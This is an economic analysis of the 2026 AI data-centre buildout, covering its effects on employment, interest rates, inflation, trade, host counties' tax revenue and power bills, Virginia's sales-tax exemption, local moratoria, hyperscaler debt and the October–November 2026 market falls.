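Conor Sen (2026), in *The AI Buildout Is Now What’s Powering the Job Market*, finds that essentially all net job growth in construction and manufacturing this year is in four industries tied to data centres and utilities, three in construction and one that makes electrical equipment. In November, when total American employment fell by 6,000, specialist contractors on non-residential buildings added 8,800 jobs, and makers of metal products, computers and electronics added 6,500. The direct contribution to GDP already includes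 the income of these American suppliers, so only the further spending that income leads to should be added.

National figures show little sign that the data-centre boom has left other builders generally short of workers. NAHB's *Data Center Boom Helps Offset Softer Construction Hiring* (2026), from the home builders' association, reports that construction job openings fell in August even though data-centre construction was 46 percent higher than a year earlier. The Associated General Contractors of America's *One-Half of Metro Areas Add Construction Jobs Over the Past 12 Months* (2026) reports that half of metropolitan areas did not add any construction jobs over the year. Shortages are more likely in particular places and trades, especially among electricians, because carpenters who have lost work on houses cannot easily replace them. Baker cites widespread reports that businesses in parts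 of the country cannot find construction workers, and adds that deportations have made this worse.

### Interest rates and other building

The money for an investment boom has to come from higher saving, from less investment elsewhere, or from abroad. Economists call it crowding out when a boom reduces other investment by making it more expensive. Private investment excluding computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent, according to Furman. Construction of non-residential buildings other than data centres and power facilities fell by 13 percent over the past year after adjusting for costs, and factory construction by 22 percent. If AI caused the whole fall in other investment, it displaced about half as much investment as it added.

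Data centre construction probably didn't cause the whole fall in factory and office building. Federal subsidies had pushed factory building to exceptional levels, so some decline was likely, and demand for offices has been weak since the pandemic. Other factors probably also contributed to the fall in housing investment, which declined at a rate of 3.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Rainey writes that data centres "squeezed out home building" that quarter, while Baker blames mortgage rates, which rose by more than a percentage point in a year. But most of that increase came in September and October, too late to explain much of the third-quarter fall, and home building had already declined in five of the previous six quarters. Baker also notes that housing vacancies rose, which gives builders less reason to build regardless of interest rates.

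How much AI has raised interest rates is also unclear. The yield on ten-year government bonds, which influences mortgage rates, rose by about one percentage point in a year, and Baker says the view that AI accounts for most of this rise is generally accepted. The argument is that investors who buy cloud companies' bonds have less money for other bonds, so the government must offer a higher yield, as Ma (2026) explains in *Wall Street used to worry that too much U.S. debt would crowd*. Kevin Warsh, the Federal Reserve chair, has endorsed a version of this argument. The large cloud companies issued $121 billion of bonds in 2025 and were on course to issue far more in 2026, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Warsh says AI's hyperscalers are part of why your borrowing costs are rising*. For comparison, the federal deficit in fiscal 2025 was about $1.8 trillion.

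The economist Robin Brooks thinks the government deficit is the main cause of high bond yields. In *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?*, Brooks (2026) bases this on national figures for saving and investment. Companies' investment exceeds their saving by much less than it did in the technology bubble of the early 2000s, while government borrowing is large by historical standards. In *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, Brooks (2026) uses the market fall of early November as a natural experiment. Investors sold AI shares because they feared tighter rules on data centres. If AI borrowing had been holding yields up, yields should have fallen too, but they hardly moved. A single week is weak evidence, since other news could have hidden the effect. The result is still notable, because investors often move money from shares into government bonds when share prices fall, which lowers yields.

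Baker also doubts that AI borrowing is the main cause of the rise in yields, and suggests that investors may expect the Federal Reserve to keep its rates higher. AI could be part of the reason for that expectation. In Furman's simulation, AI raises interest rates without any shortage of lenders, because it adds to demand and the central bank responds. *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026), an article on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, describes how expected productivity gains can support share prices and spending years before the gains arrive. AI has probably contributed to the rise in yields, but there is no good evidence that it accounts for most of it.

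### Chips, computers and inflation

There is much stronger evidence that the spending has raised the prices of goods that data centres use. *AI's Imprint on Prices and Inflation*, by O'Trakoun (2026) of the Richmond Fed, shows that producer prices for semiconductors and other electronic components were 26 percent higher in April 2026 than a year earlier, the largest rise in records going back to 1984. Prices for switchgear, the equipment that controls electrical circuits, were also rising at double-digit rates. Because factories take years to build, a sudden rise in demand for a component means other buyers have to pay more or go without.

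Apple raised the prices of MacBooks and iPads by 17 to 25 percent in June and blamed demand for memory and storage, according to Schwab's *AI Buildout Adds to Fed's Inflation Concerns* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Goldman's analysts expected the prices of computers and non-Apple smartphones to rise about 10 percent over the year.

The effect on overall inflation is smaller, because these goods make up little of household spending. Software and accessories are a little over 1 percent of consumption, but their prices rose by 14.5 percent in the year to May, which added more than 0.15 percentage points to inflation. O'Trakoun warns that some of this may be measurement error. When a subscription costs more because it now includes an AI assistant, the statistics do not adjust for the better product. Carollo and colleagues nevertheless conclude that AI has raised prices enough to increase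 headline inflation.

Abo-Zaid (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Inflation*, estimates that AI added about 0.2 percentage points a year to inflation between 2007 and 2025. Most of that period came before ChatGPT, and the underlying index combines patents and investment with data-centre activity, so the estimate is of limited use for judging the present build-out, although the paper does find that the effect has been growing. The effect could later reverse if AI makes production cheaper. According to the New York Fed article, AI lowers inflation only if it raises productivity faster than it raises the cost of adopting it.

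### The countries that make the hardware

Much of what American buyers pay for hardware goes abroad. About 90 percent of the equipment for high-technology sectors is imported, mostly from East Asia, according to Fiori and colleagues. World trade in three customs categories that cover servers, graphics cards and their parts came to $272 billion in the first half of 2025, 65 percent more than a year earlier, according to *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (De Soyres, Haag and colleagues, 2026). Some of the increase came from buyers stocking up early. The categories also include some products unrelated to AI and leave out other equipment that data centres need.

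Taiwan has gained most visibly. In the second quarter of 2025, its exports of these goods to the United States were equal to about 14 percent of its GDP. Exports are counted at their full price, including any imported parts, so this figure is not AI's share of Taiwanese GDP. The same caution applies to Mexico, which assembles servers for the American market largely from imported components, many of them Taiwanese. Vietnam's exports have also grown quickly, and more of them go to other countries.

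Fiori and colleagues studied earlier technology booms to find out how such booms affect the exporters' whole economies. They used American data for 1993–2019 to isolate "investment-specific" shocks, which are technical advances that permanently lower the price of capital goods and that firms can use only by buying new equipment. After these shocks, GDP rose by similar amounts in Taiwan, South Korea and Mexico. Canada trades heavily with the United States but gained much less, because it sells little of this equipment.

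In the United States, a typical shock of this kind widened the current account deficit by about 0.2 percent of GDP for several quarters, compared with an average deficit of 3 percent of GDP over the period. The current account is the balance of trade plus income from abroad. Import prices rose by about 1 percent in the first year. The present boom does not fully fit this pattern, because the method identifies shocks by a lasting fall in the relative price of equipment, and chips and computers have recently become more expensive. Fiori and colleagues expect the deficit to last longer this time because companies plan to keep buying.

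AI spending has had no clear effect on the overall trade balance so far. Furman finds the balance roughly unchanged, because the deficit in AI equipment has grown while the rest of the deficit has shrunk. Baker points to a recent deterioration, with the inflation-adjusted trade deficit reaching an annual rate of $1.32 trillion in the third quarter of 2026, just below the record from early 2025, when companies stocked up ahead of tariffs. Chips and related products account for most of the increase, but exports also fell at a rate of 5.4 percent, with declines in farm products, cars and foreign tourism.

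## What data centres bring to the places that host them

Most of the hardware in an American data centre comes from abroad, and little of the rest comes from the county that hosts it. The host community gets construction work, a small number of permanent jobs and tax revenue. In exchange, it provides land, water and power, and often a tax exemption.

Virginia has the best records of what data centres bring to the places that host them. Its northern counties form the largest data-centre market in the world, and the state's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission examined the industry in *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024). A typical building there covers 250,000 square feet and costs $250–325 million to build and equip. Construction takes 12 to 18 months, with about 1,500 people on site at the peak. About 50 people work full-time in the finished building, half of them contractors such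 as electricians and guards, and average pay is about $100,000 a year.

Large data centre campuses employ more people than smaller ones. Bahar and Wright report in *Data Centers And Local Labor Markets* that Meta's campus in Sarpy County, Nebraska, cost over $2.5 billion and employed 1,300 workers at the peak of construction and more than 300 operating staff.

Building a single data centre provides about as much work as running it for two decades, though peak headcounts make construction look more important than that. If a site averages 750 workers for 18 months and then employs 50 permanent staff for 20 years, construction provides about 1,100 years of work and operation provides 1,000. But the construction work ends within two years, and some of it goes to people from other counties.

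### Why estimates of jobs differ

Statewide job totals are far larger because they include jobs at suppliers ("indirect" jobs) and in the shops and restaurants where workers spend their wages ("induced" jobs). *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) describes the usual method, input–output analysis, which multiplies direct jobs by ratios taken from past links between industries. JLARC's consultants used this method to estimate that data centres support 74,000 jobs in Virginia, just over 1 percent of the state's employment. Of these, 59,000 depend on construction, and only 4,400 are the data-centre companies' own operating staff.

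The Northern Virginia Technology Council, an industry group, has a job total only 6 percent above the auditors', so in this case the method matters more than who paid for the study. NVTC's *Virginia data centers supported 78,140 jobs and $31.4 billion in economic output* starts from 12,140 operating jobs and adds 3.5 jobs elsewhere for each, which makes about 54,600. The other 23,500 are presumably construction jobs and the jobs that depend on them.

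The main weakness of input–output studies, as the economist Michael Hicks points out in *Data Centers and Local Job Creation*, is that they count gross jobs, as if every job at a data centre were an additional job for the region. They therefore include construction workers who only moved from one building site to another, as Goldman Sachs's national construction figure does, and they add the restaurant jobs that those workers' wages already supported. Adding up several years of these estimates inflates the count further, because someone who works on a campus for five years is counted as five jobs.

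Companies use the same method abroad. *Data Centers* (2026) reports that two of them commissioned an estimate in Brazil that a 100-megawatt AI centre would create 12,560 direct and indirect jobs during construction and 1,860 permanent ones. That is about six times as many permanent jobs as the operating staff at Meta's Nebraska campus, so most of them would probably be outside the centre itself.

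### Comparing host counties with similar places

To measure the net effect, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without the data centre. Companies choose places with cheap land, power and fibre-optic cable, and those places were often growing faster already. Dany Bahar and Greg Wright, in Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects*, therefore compared employment in places that got a data centre with employment in places where companies had announced one and then cancelled it. They used 52 cancelled projects, about 1,500 facilities and records for 2003–2024.

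In the decade after a first large data centre opened, employment rose by 56 percent in data processing and 43 percent in telecommunications. In a typical county that means 100–200 jobs. Wages did not change, and home prices rose by 2–5 percent, which helps owners and hurts renters. The comparison with places where projects were cancelled is good but not perfect, since a company may cancel because the local economy or power supply fell short of its expectations. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft all donate to Brookings, though the results are hardly favourable to them.

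Daniel Yue and Yiyang Zeng compared changes in host counties with changes elsewhere over the same period and found larger gains. Georgia Tech's *Data Centers Are Booming. Who Benefits?* reports that employment rose by about 3.5 percent after an opening, wages by 5 percent and household income by about 2 percent. In a county with 50,000 jobs, 3.5 percent is 1,750 jobs, roughly ten times Bahar and Wright's figure. Yue and Zeng count jobs in every industry, which explains part of the gap, and the host counties' earlier growth may explain some of it. Employment rose measurably only in metropolitan counties, although unemployment fell slightly in rural ones.

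In *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the bias that arises because companies choose where to build. They used older facts about each county, such as its distance from long-haul fibre cables, together with the industry's growth abroad, to predict where data centres would grow. In the May version of the paper, growth in data centres raised local employment, but the effect was no longer statistically significant when they compared only counties in the same state. A cruder check put the gain from ever having a data centre at nearly a fifth of county employment over 25 years. That is far too large for buildings with so few staff, which suggests that the method was still picking out places that would have grown anyway.

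One of its predictors was a county's share of the country's college-educated urban population in 1980, which could easily have boosted growth in ways unrelated to data centres. Alvarez and colleagues have since replaced it with measures of terrain and of access points to the fibre network, which do not systematically predict how counties fared before the data-centre boom. They still find gains in employment, wages and income, so the benefits probably extend beyond the centres.

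Hicks's preliminary study of Texas is the least encouraging. Across 254 counties, each data-centre opening added about 195 jobs in non-residential construction but no significant net gain in the information sector, which includes data centres. New data-centre jobs seem to have replaced others, for instance in telecommunications. A permanent gain of at most a few hundred jobs, larger in cities than in the countryside, fits these studies better than the thousands that input–output models predict.

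### Counties that live well on data centres

Tax revenue is the strongest local argument for data centres. Loudoun County in northern Virginia got 31 percent of its local revenue from them in the 2023 fiscal year, according to JLARC. *How do data centers benefit the state's economy?*, a handout for Minnesota legislators, puts their property tax payments there at $733 million in 2024. Data centres place little demand on schools and roads, so the county has most of this money left for other purposes. The industry itself estimates, in PRWeb's *Virginia data centers supported 78,140 jobs and $31.4 billion in economic output*, that data centres pay Loudoun about $26 for every dollar of services they use.

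Officials in Loudoun and neighbouring Prince William told the auditors that the money had let them cut tax rates on homes. Mecklenburg, a rural county that attracted Microsoft, used it to build schools. Donald Trump has said that communities which refuse data centres are "making a mistake" because they lose jobs and "tremendous tax revenue" (The Daily Signal's *Data Center Tax Break Under Fire*), and he is right about the revenue for a county like Loudoun.

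Few counties get as large a share of their revenue from data centres as Loudoun does. The share is 7 percent in Prince William and less than 1 percent in at least one of the other three Virginia localities with mature markets. The revenue depends heavily on the tax rate. Computers worth $150 million would yield $10.8 million in tax over five years in one Virginia county, but $0.4 million in another that had cut its rate to attract the industry.

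### Virginia's tax exemption

Virginia waives its sales tax on servers and other data centre equipment. The Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026) puts the tax waived in the 2025 fiscal year at $1.94 billion, and estimates the revenue that that year's investment and jobs will yield by 2029. The table divides the waived tax between the state and its localities in the same proportions as in 2023, when JLARC attributed about 74 percent to the state.

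| Virginia, fiscal year 2025, $ billion | State | Local and regional | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales tax waived | 1.43 | 0.51 | 1.94 |
| Expected revenue, 2025–2029 | 0.99 | 2.08 | 3.07 |
| Difference | −0.43 | +1.56 | +1.13 |

Virginia's counties gain a lot from data centres, but the state loses money. On these figures, the state gets back about 70 cents for each dollar of tax it waives, while JLARC estimates only 48 cents. Even the lower figure is slightly better than the 41 cents that Virginia's business incentives return on average.

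The exemption is a very expensive way to create jobs. Data centres reported 1,610 new jobs that year, so the state and its localities waived $1.2 million for each. It is fairer to divide the waived tax by all 9,395 jobs at these companies, because much of the equipment goes into existing centres. The result is $207,000 per job per year, about twice what the average worker earns. Supporters can answer that the exemption is meant to bring in tax revenue and that jobs are a bonus.

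Whether Virginia gains from the exemption depends on how many data centres would have come anyway. The department assumes that only 10 percent would have. If so, the exemption gains the state and its localities $1.25 billion on two years of investment. On the department's figures, the gain disappears if about a quarter would have come anyway. The department also treats existing jobs as saved by the exemption, and it relies on figures that the companies reported and nobody checked.

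Bahar and Wright think that power, land and fibre, rather than tax breaks, determine where the largest companies build. Incentives in the counties they choose are only about 2 percent of construction investment. But a small saving can decide between two similar sites, and JLARC found that every state bordering Virginia offers a tax exemption. That is a good reason for Virginia to keep its own, but nationally it means that states are paying largely to move data centres from one state to another.

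The Commonwealth Institute's *Virginia data center tax exemption*, which argues against the policy, notes that legislators in 2016 expected the exemption to cost $56.6 million in 2021, and that five companies received 82 percent of the benefit. Legislators considered abolishing the exemption in 2026, but kept it and added a tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour on data centres' electricity (Wingfield, *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax*, 2026). The tax runs for two years and can raise at most $600 million a year, less than a third of what the exemption cost in 2025.

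### Household electricity bills

A data centre can raise or lower other customers' bills, because utilities spread the fixed costs of power stations and lines over all the electricity they sell. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so it charges 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover them. If a data centre buys another 2 billion kilowatt-hours and the utility has capacity to spare, the charge falls to 8.3 cents. If the utility must spend an extra $300 million a year to serve the data centre, the charge rises to 10.8 cents. If the data centre then closes while the utility is still paying for the new equipment, the charge for the remaining customers rises to 13 cents.

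Across the United States, growing electricity demand has so far been associated with lower prices, according to Rhodium Group's *Caught in the Current* (2026). E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) cites similar results from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, except in the area served by PJM, the grid operator for 65 million people in Virginia and twelve other states. Nationally, residential rates rose by about 32 percent between July 2020 and July 2025, while consumer prices overall rose by about 25 percent.

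There is strong evidence that data centres have raised electricity costs in the PJM region. PJM pays power stations to be available when demand peaks, and sets the payment by auction. Every station gets the price of the last one needed, so a small shortage raises the payment to all of them. The total bill rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in one year, and Bahar and Wright attribute nearly two-thirds of the increase to data centres. That is about $8 billion, or $120 for each person in the region, although businesses pay part of it. Rhodium says that data centres that are still only proposed have already raised prices there.

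Studies of individual counties can miss price increases that come through a regional electricity auction. An auction that covers thirteen states also raises prices in counties without data centres, so comparing neighbouring counties will not detect the increase. Yue and Zeng find that electricity prices rise by about 5 percent after a data centre opens, in the areas where they can measure the effect cleanly. In the May version of Alvarez and colleagues' paper, the effect almost vanished within states, but the revised version finds price increases that emerge later.

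Virginia's data centres were paying their full share of existing costs in 2024, according to a study that JLARC commissioned. But JLARC expects their growth to add $14–37 a month to a typical household's bill by 2040, before inflation, because the state will need so many new power plants and lines. Regulators can limit this increase by putting data centres in a separate customer class and charging them for the equipment they need. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (2026) reviews special tariffs of this kind, among other recent measures. These tariffs protect households better from the cost of new lines than from a regional shortage of power.

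### Water, noise and air

Some Virginia data centres use less water than a household, and most use no more than a large office building, but a few use far more. Their total use still matters where water is scarce, and Alvarez and colleagues find that withdrawals for public supply rise persistently as data centres grow. Noise is a problem mainly for people who live nearby. A third of Virginia's centres are near homes, and some residents say the constant low hum affects their well-being, though it rarely breaks noise ordinances.

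Nearly all the centres keep diesel generators for power cuts. The generators produce less than 4 percent of northern Virginia's nitrogen oxide emissions and at most 0.1 percent of its fine particle emissions, because operators run them mostly for maintenance tests. These figures exclude pollution from the power stations that supply the centres, and JLARC's estimates of economic benefit do not deduct anything for it.

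### Moratoria and the November 2026 vote

By mid-2026 many communities had decided the exchange was a bad one. Kiplinger's *Virginia Approves First-of-Its-Kind Data Center Power Consumption Tax* cites a Gallup poll in which 71 percent of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, more than opposed a nuclear power plant. Over 100 localities had passed moratoria, according to Bahar and Wright. In March Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium that would last until Congress passes laws on AI safety, workers and the environment.

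Maine's legislature passed the first statewide moratorium on new data centres in the spring. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it would have stopped a $550 million plan to turn a closed paper mill into a data centre (Athens County Independent, *Why better‑off cities and towns see more benefits from data centers*). She did sign a ban on state tax incentives for the industry. On July 14, New York became the first state to impose a pause. Governor Kathy Hochul's order blocks new centres that need more than 50 megawatts (Data Center Watch, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*, 2026) for up to a year (ABC News, *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers*, 2026).

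On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured limits in 40 of them, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) on the election site Ballotpedia. They approved five complete bans, twelve partial bans, three six-month moratoria and seven milder measures, and rejected 13 proposals that would have helped or endorsed data centres. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a review requirement for large developments. Nine of the 41 measures were non-binding.

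Voters' reported concerns include electricity costs and local control (Betz, 2026, *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, Fox Business), as well as pollution (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*). These measures tend to reach the ballot where a project has already caused a dispute, so the figure of 40 out of 41 overstates opposition nationwide, but the Gallup poll also found opposition.

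It is harder to say how much data centres affected the other races. MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, call the backlash a crucial element in the Democrats' victories that day, but they cite no evidence on why people voted as they did. They also cite an estimate that 41 percent of planned capacity is in states that support a pause. Not all of that investment is at risk, because a company turned away by one town can often build in another. The town that refused then loses the tax revenue, but the only loss to the country is from the delay and the less suitable site.

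## Debt, falling markets and the cost of a slowdown

The big cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, used to pay for data centres with cash from their other businesses, but that cash no longer covers their plans. Free cash flow is what a company has left after paying for its operations and investments. It turned negative at most American hyperscalers in 2026, according to the European Central Bank's (ECB) November review of financial risks, which Croucher (2026) describes in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*. The ECB also cites forecasts that the largest American technology companies could spend about $5.5 trillion by 2030, a sixth of what the United States produces in a year.

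When a company wastes borrowed money rather than its own profits, its lenders lose along with its shareholders, and they may then lend less to everyone else. Debt therefore makes a failed boom more dangerous. It has also given opponents of slowing AI one of their main arguments, that so much now depends on AI spending that stopping it would cause a recession.

### From profits to borrowed money

In 2025, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and the software company Oracle sold bonds worth more than three times their average for the previous five years (Eufinger and Sakasai, 2026, *An AI debt wave meets uneven balance-sheet risk*). The sums have grown since. In a single week of October 2026, Microsoft raised $25 billion from bonds, Elon Musk said that SpaceX had closed $40 billion of debt financing, and Meta announced plans to raise $95 billion by selling new shares (Ma, 2026, *An AI slowdown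 that takes some air out of the exuberance*).

Most of these companies can easily afford the interest so far. The five paid about $10 billion in a year, while Google alone generated roughly $64 billion in cash flow in one quarter, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech’s AI debt just hit $350bn*. Oracle is the exception, with debts of about 2.5 times its annual sales. In July the rating agency S&P cut Oracle's credit rating to one level above "junk", and its analysts admitted they had "continually underestimated" how much the company would have to invest and lease (The Stack). Heavy bond sales have also raised the hyperscalers' borrowing costs, though ECB president Lagarde (2026) told the European Parliament that the effects on similar European corporate bonds had been small and temporary.

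Much of the borrowing does not appear as debt in the cloud companies' accounts. A cloud company can set up a joint venture with an investment firm and sign a contract to use the data centre the venture will build. The venture then borrows against the promised payments from banks, bond investors or private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly to companies. Meta financed its $27 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana this way, and the investment firm Blue Owl Capital owns 80 percent of the venture. The venture's bonds had a good credit rating, A+, but yielded 6.58 percent, which suggests investors thought they were riskier than the rating implied.

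Under American accounting rules, a lease does not count as a liability until the building goes into use. The ECB estimates that by mid-2026 eight companies, including Nvidia and Anthropic, had made more than $4 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments, well above the liabilities on their balance sheets. The Federal Reserve, using a different method, counted over $3 trillion at seven companies (Lichtenberg, 2026, *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*). *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation of central banks, calls such arrangements "shadow borrowing". The totals sound worse than they are, because most of the money is for the use of data centres and, like the rent on a shop, is not all due today. But the companies will still have to pay it if demand from their customers falls.

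Another worry is that chipmakers are funding some of the demand for their own chips. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends it on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales before any outside customer has paid for anything. Nvidia owns stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and the cloud company CoreWeave, all of which need its chips. In the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), Vice-President Boris Vujčić wrote that such circular financing makes it hard to gauge how much demand there really is.

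Experts disagree about how dangerous this is. In January, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) judged the risks to financial stability moderate in another BIS paper, *Financing the AI boom*. Slok (2026) argues in a paper for an ECB conference that this boom has safer funding than earlier ones, because much of the money comes from pension funds and insurers, which cannot face a run as banks can. He writes that a data centre that lasts 20 years suits a pension fund that must pay its members over 20 years. The building lasts that long, but at Alphabet most of the money goes to the equipment inside, which lasts about six years.

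### What a data centre has to earn

Suppose a company spends $100 billion, of which $65 billion goes on servers that last six years and $35 billion on buildings and power equipment that last twenty. Investors want a return of 12 percent a year, the rate that the research firm Gartner assumes. The fixed yearly payment that repays a sum over n years at a rate of return r is

payment = sum × r ÷ (1 − 1/(1 + r)ⁿ)

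This gives $15.8 billion a year for the servers and $4.7 billion for the buildings, so the company needs $20.5 billion a year left after paying for electricity, staff and other running costs. The table shows how this total changes with other assumptions.

| Life of the servers | Return | Needed each year, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 12% | 20.5 |
| 3 years | 12% | 31.7 |
| 6 years | 6% | 16.3 |
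| 20 years, like the buildings | 12% | 13.4 |

Halving the return lowers the bill by a fifth, while halving the life of the servers raises it by more than half. A working chip can become worthless if a newer one does the same job with much less electricity. Lenders should therefore worry more about how fast chips improve than about interest rates.

Long loans make this worse. If the company borrowed the whole $100 billion for 20 years at 6.5 percent and repaid it in equal instalments, it would still owe $82 billion after six years. By then its $65 billion of servers would be worn out or obsolete, and it would have to replace them, probably with another loan.

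The four largest builders will spend about $730 billion in 2026. On the assumptions in the first row, that year's spending has to bring in about $150 billion a year. If they spent the same every year, they would need about $900 billion a year by the sixth year. Not all of this spending goes on AI, but the $900 billion is close to Dean Baker's estimate that the AI companies need at least $1 trillion a year to break even, and more likely $1.5 trillion. In *The AI Economics Don’t Add Up*, Baker (2026) doubts that they can get it. He argues that most customers could use cheap models that cost 50 cents for enough text to fill 75 twenty-page papers. At that price, $1 trillion would buy 150 trillion papers, far more than anyone needs. But software agents can work through enormous amounts of text that no one ever reads, and many customers pay far more for better models. Baker's argument is stronger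 as a warning that competition could push prices down towards those of the cheapest adequate model.

In October, Gartner (2026) made the best-known comparison of spending with revenue. It calculated that the owners of AI data centres would need $8.5 trillion in revenue through 2030 to cover their investment, financing costs and a 12 percent return. It expects them to get at most $3.6 trillion, leaving a gap of $4.9 trillion (Hong, 2026, *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself*).

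The gap is partly due to timing. Gartner expects global AI investment of $7.5 trillion from 2025 through 2030, with nearly $2 trillion of it in 2030. It appears to set almost all of that against revenue earned by the end of 2030, although servers bought that year will work until about 2036 and the buildings will last much longer. A fairer test would compare each year's revenue with the payment due that year, as in the example above, and would show a smaller gap. Even so, Gartner doesn't expect the owners to earn 12 percent before the end of 2032, and it thinks they may have to write off over $4 trillion by then. It also predicts that more than 80 percent of "neoclouds", smaller companies such as CoreWeave that specialise in renting out AI chips, will stop operating independently by 2030. It says most of them will not recover their costs before a new generation of chips replaces the one they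 bought (Gibson, 2026, *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment*).

There is also evidence that the investment can be profitable. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a rack of chips in constant use earns back its cost in about a year, which implies returns far above 12 percent, at least while computing is scarce. The ECB accepts that hyperscalers' earnings have so far broadly kept up with expectations, and Anthropic's cash flow turned positive in the first half of 2026. But today's high rents encourage more building, and the extra supply may bring rents down before the loans are repaid.

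### What railways and fibre left behind

Investors can lose a lot of money on a technology that succeeds. British railway shares lost about two-thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850, yet trains still run on many of the lines those investors paid for. After the panic of 1893, court-appointed receivers ran about a quarter of America's railway mileage. In the telecoms boom of the late 1990s, companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than anyone needed, and many went bankrupt. Croucher cites Richmond Fed research which found that demand eventually caught up and the networks did not go to waste.

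Society kept the railways and the cables even though the investors lost money, and defenders of the AI boom sometimes take comfort from that. An AI crash would leave less of lasting use. Cable can lie unused in the ground for ten years until customers arrive, because most of its cost is in the digging. After an AI crash, users would inherit the buildings and grid connections, which are about a third of the investment, along with a few years of very cheap computing and whatever researchers had learned.

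The wider damage has varied even more than the investors' losses. The American recession of 2001, after the telecoms and dot-com crash, lasted eight months and was mild, because much of the loss fell on shareholders. The railway panics of 1873 and 1893 brought down banks and led to long depressions, and the housing crash of 2008 did much the same. The ECB thinks that European banks have little direct exposure to AI shares and debt, but could still suffer through their links with investment funds and other lenders. If AI companies fail, the wider harm will depend heavily on who lent them the money.

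### The falls of October and November 2026

After public calls in September to slow AI development, investors were weighing what a slowdown might cost them, according to AFP's *Slow the AI race?* (2026). They had a lot to lose because optimism about AI had been the main reason share prices rose for a year, despite a war with Iran and expensive energy.

The large falls began in mid-October. CoreWeave's shares dropped 17 percent shortly after Gartner published its figures. On October 29, Alphabet fell by about 12 percent, its worst day on record, after reporting that its cash flow had become more negative. Technology shares fell again after the elections of November 3, losing about $3 trillion in value. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on November 12 over a personal scandal involving a suspected Chinese agent. The following week, the Nasdaq, a stock market dominated by technology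 companies, fell by 10 percent, its steepest weekly drop since 2020, and its companies lost over $4 trillion in value.

Donald Trump blamed the market's fall in early November on the election, in which the Democrats won widely. MacCarthy and Klaus call this a rewriting of history, because AI shares had already fallen sharply in October. They think investors had realised that revenue would not match the spending. The timing of the October fall supports them, but fear of regulation could still have triggered the fall in early November, as Brooks argues.

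High interest rates made AI shares vulnerable throughout. A $100 profit ten years from now is worth $68 today if investors can earn 4 percent elsewhere, and $61 if they can earn 5 percent. Ten-year government bonds now yield nearly 5 percent, so shares whose value depends on distant profits should be worth less. High rates cannot explain the timing of the early November fall, though, because Brooks found that yields hardly moved that week.

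Nvidia's crisis mainly helps explain the last week of selling. The company's shares fell by 23 percent, even though it had just reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, more than double that of a year earlier. Croucher argues that trouble at one company cannot explain a fall across the whole market, and points to Anthropic's stock market listing, which tested how much investors would pay. But when Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on November 23, the company's shares soared and American stock futures rebounded sharply, so the crisis probably caused a good part of that week's selling.

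Doubts about returns best explain October's falls, and November's probably had several causes. Even if fear of regulation caused the whole $3 trillion loss, that figure would not measure what regulation costs the country. Share prices reflect the profits that shareholders expect. A rule that lowers those profits by making AI companies pay for safety tests costs the country something, but if it lowers them by reducing what customers pay for computing, the customers gain most of what shareholders lose. Share prices also leave out nearly all the harm that a rule might prevent.

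### Would slowing AI cause a recession?

The claim that the economy cannot afford a slowdown mixes up three costs: money companies have already spent, a recession, and the output AI would have produced later.

Money already spent should not affect the decision, because nobody can get it back. Suppose an unfinished data centre has cost $10 billion and needs another $2 billion. The company should finish it if it will then be worth $5 billion, but stop if it will be worth only $1 billion. Existing data centres would keep running during a slowdown, and their owners could charge more because they would face fewer new competitors.

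Wolfers (2026), in *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?*, accepts that slowing AI could mean losing investors' bet on it, and says Americans should get "a little more comfortable" with that. He argues that the investment equals only a year or two of GDP growth, which is tiny beside both the possible gains from AI and the possible harm. His figure is right for the money spent so far. Hyperscalers' combined spending in 2025 and 2026 equals about 3.6 percent of a year's GDP, or roughly a year and a half of normal growth. The $5.5 trillion forecast for 2030 would equal seven or eight years of growth, but most of that money is still unspent, so a slowdown would free it for other uses.

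Wolfers's comparison leaves out the more serious harm of a recession. Furman's simulation suggests that the build-out and the rise in AI share prices have together raised GDP by about 0.6 percent. A sudden stop would probably lower GDP by more than that at first, because the simulation includes the Federal Reserve's response, and lower interest rates take a year or more to take full effect. Falling share prices could do greater damage. If shareholders spend 4 to 14 cents less for each dollar they lose, a lasting loss of $4 trillion would reduce consumer spending by $160–560 billion a year, or 0.5–1.7 percent of GDP. That could be enough to cause a recession in an economy that grows by about 2 percent a year.

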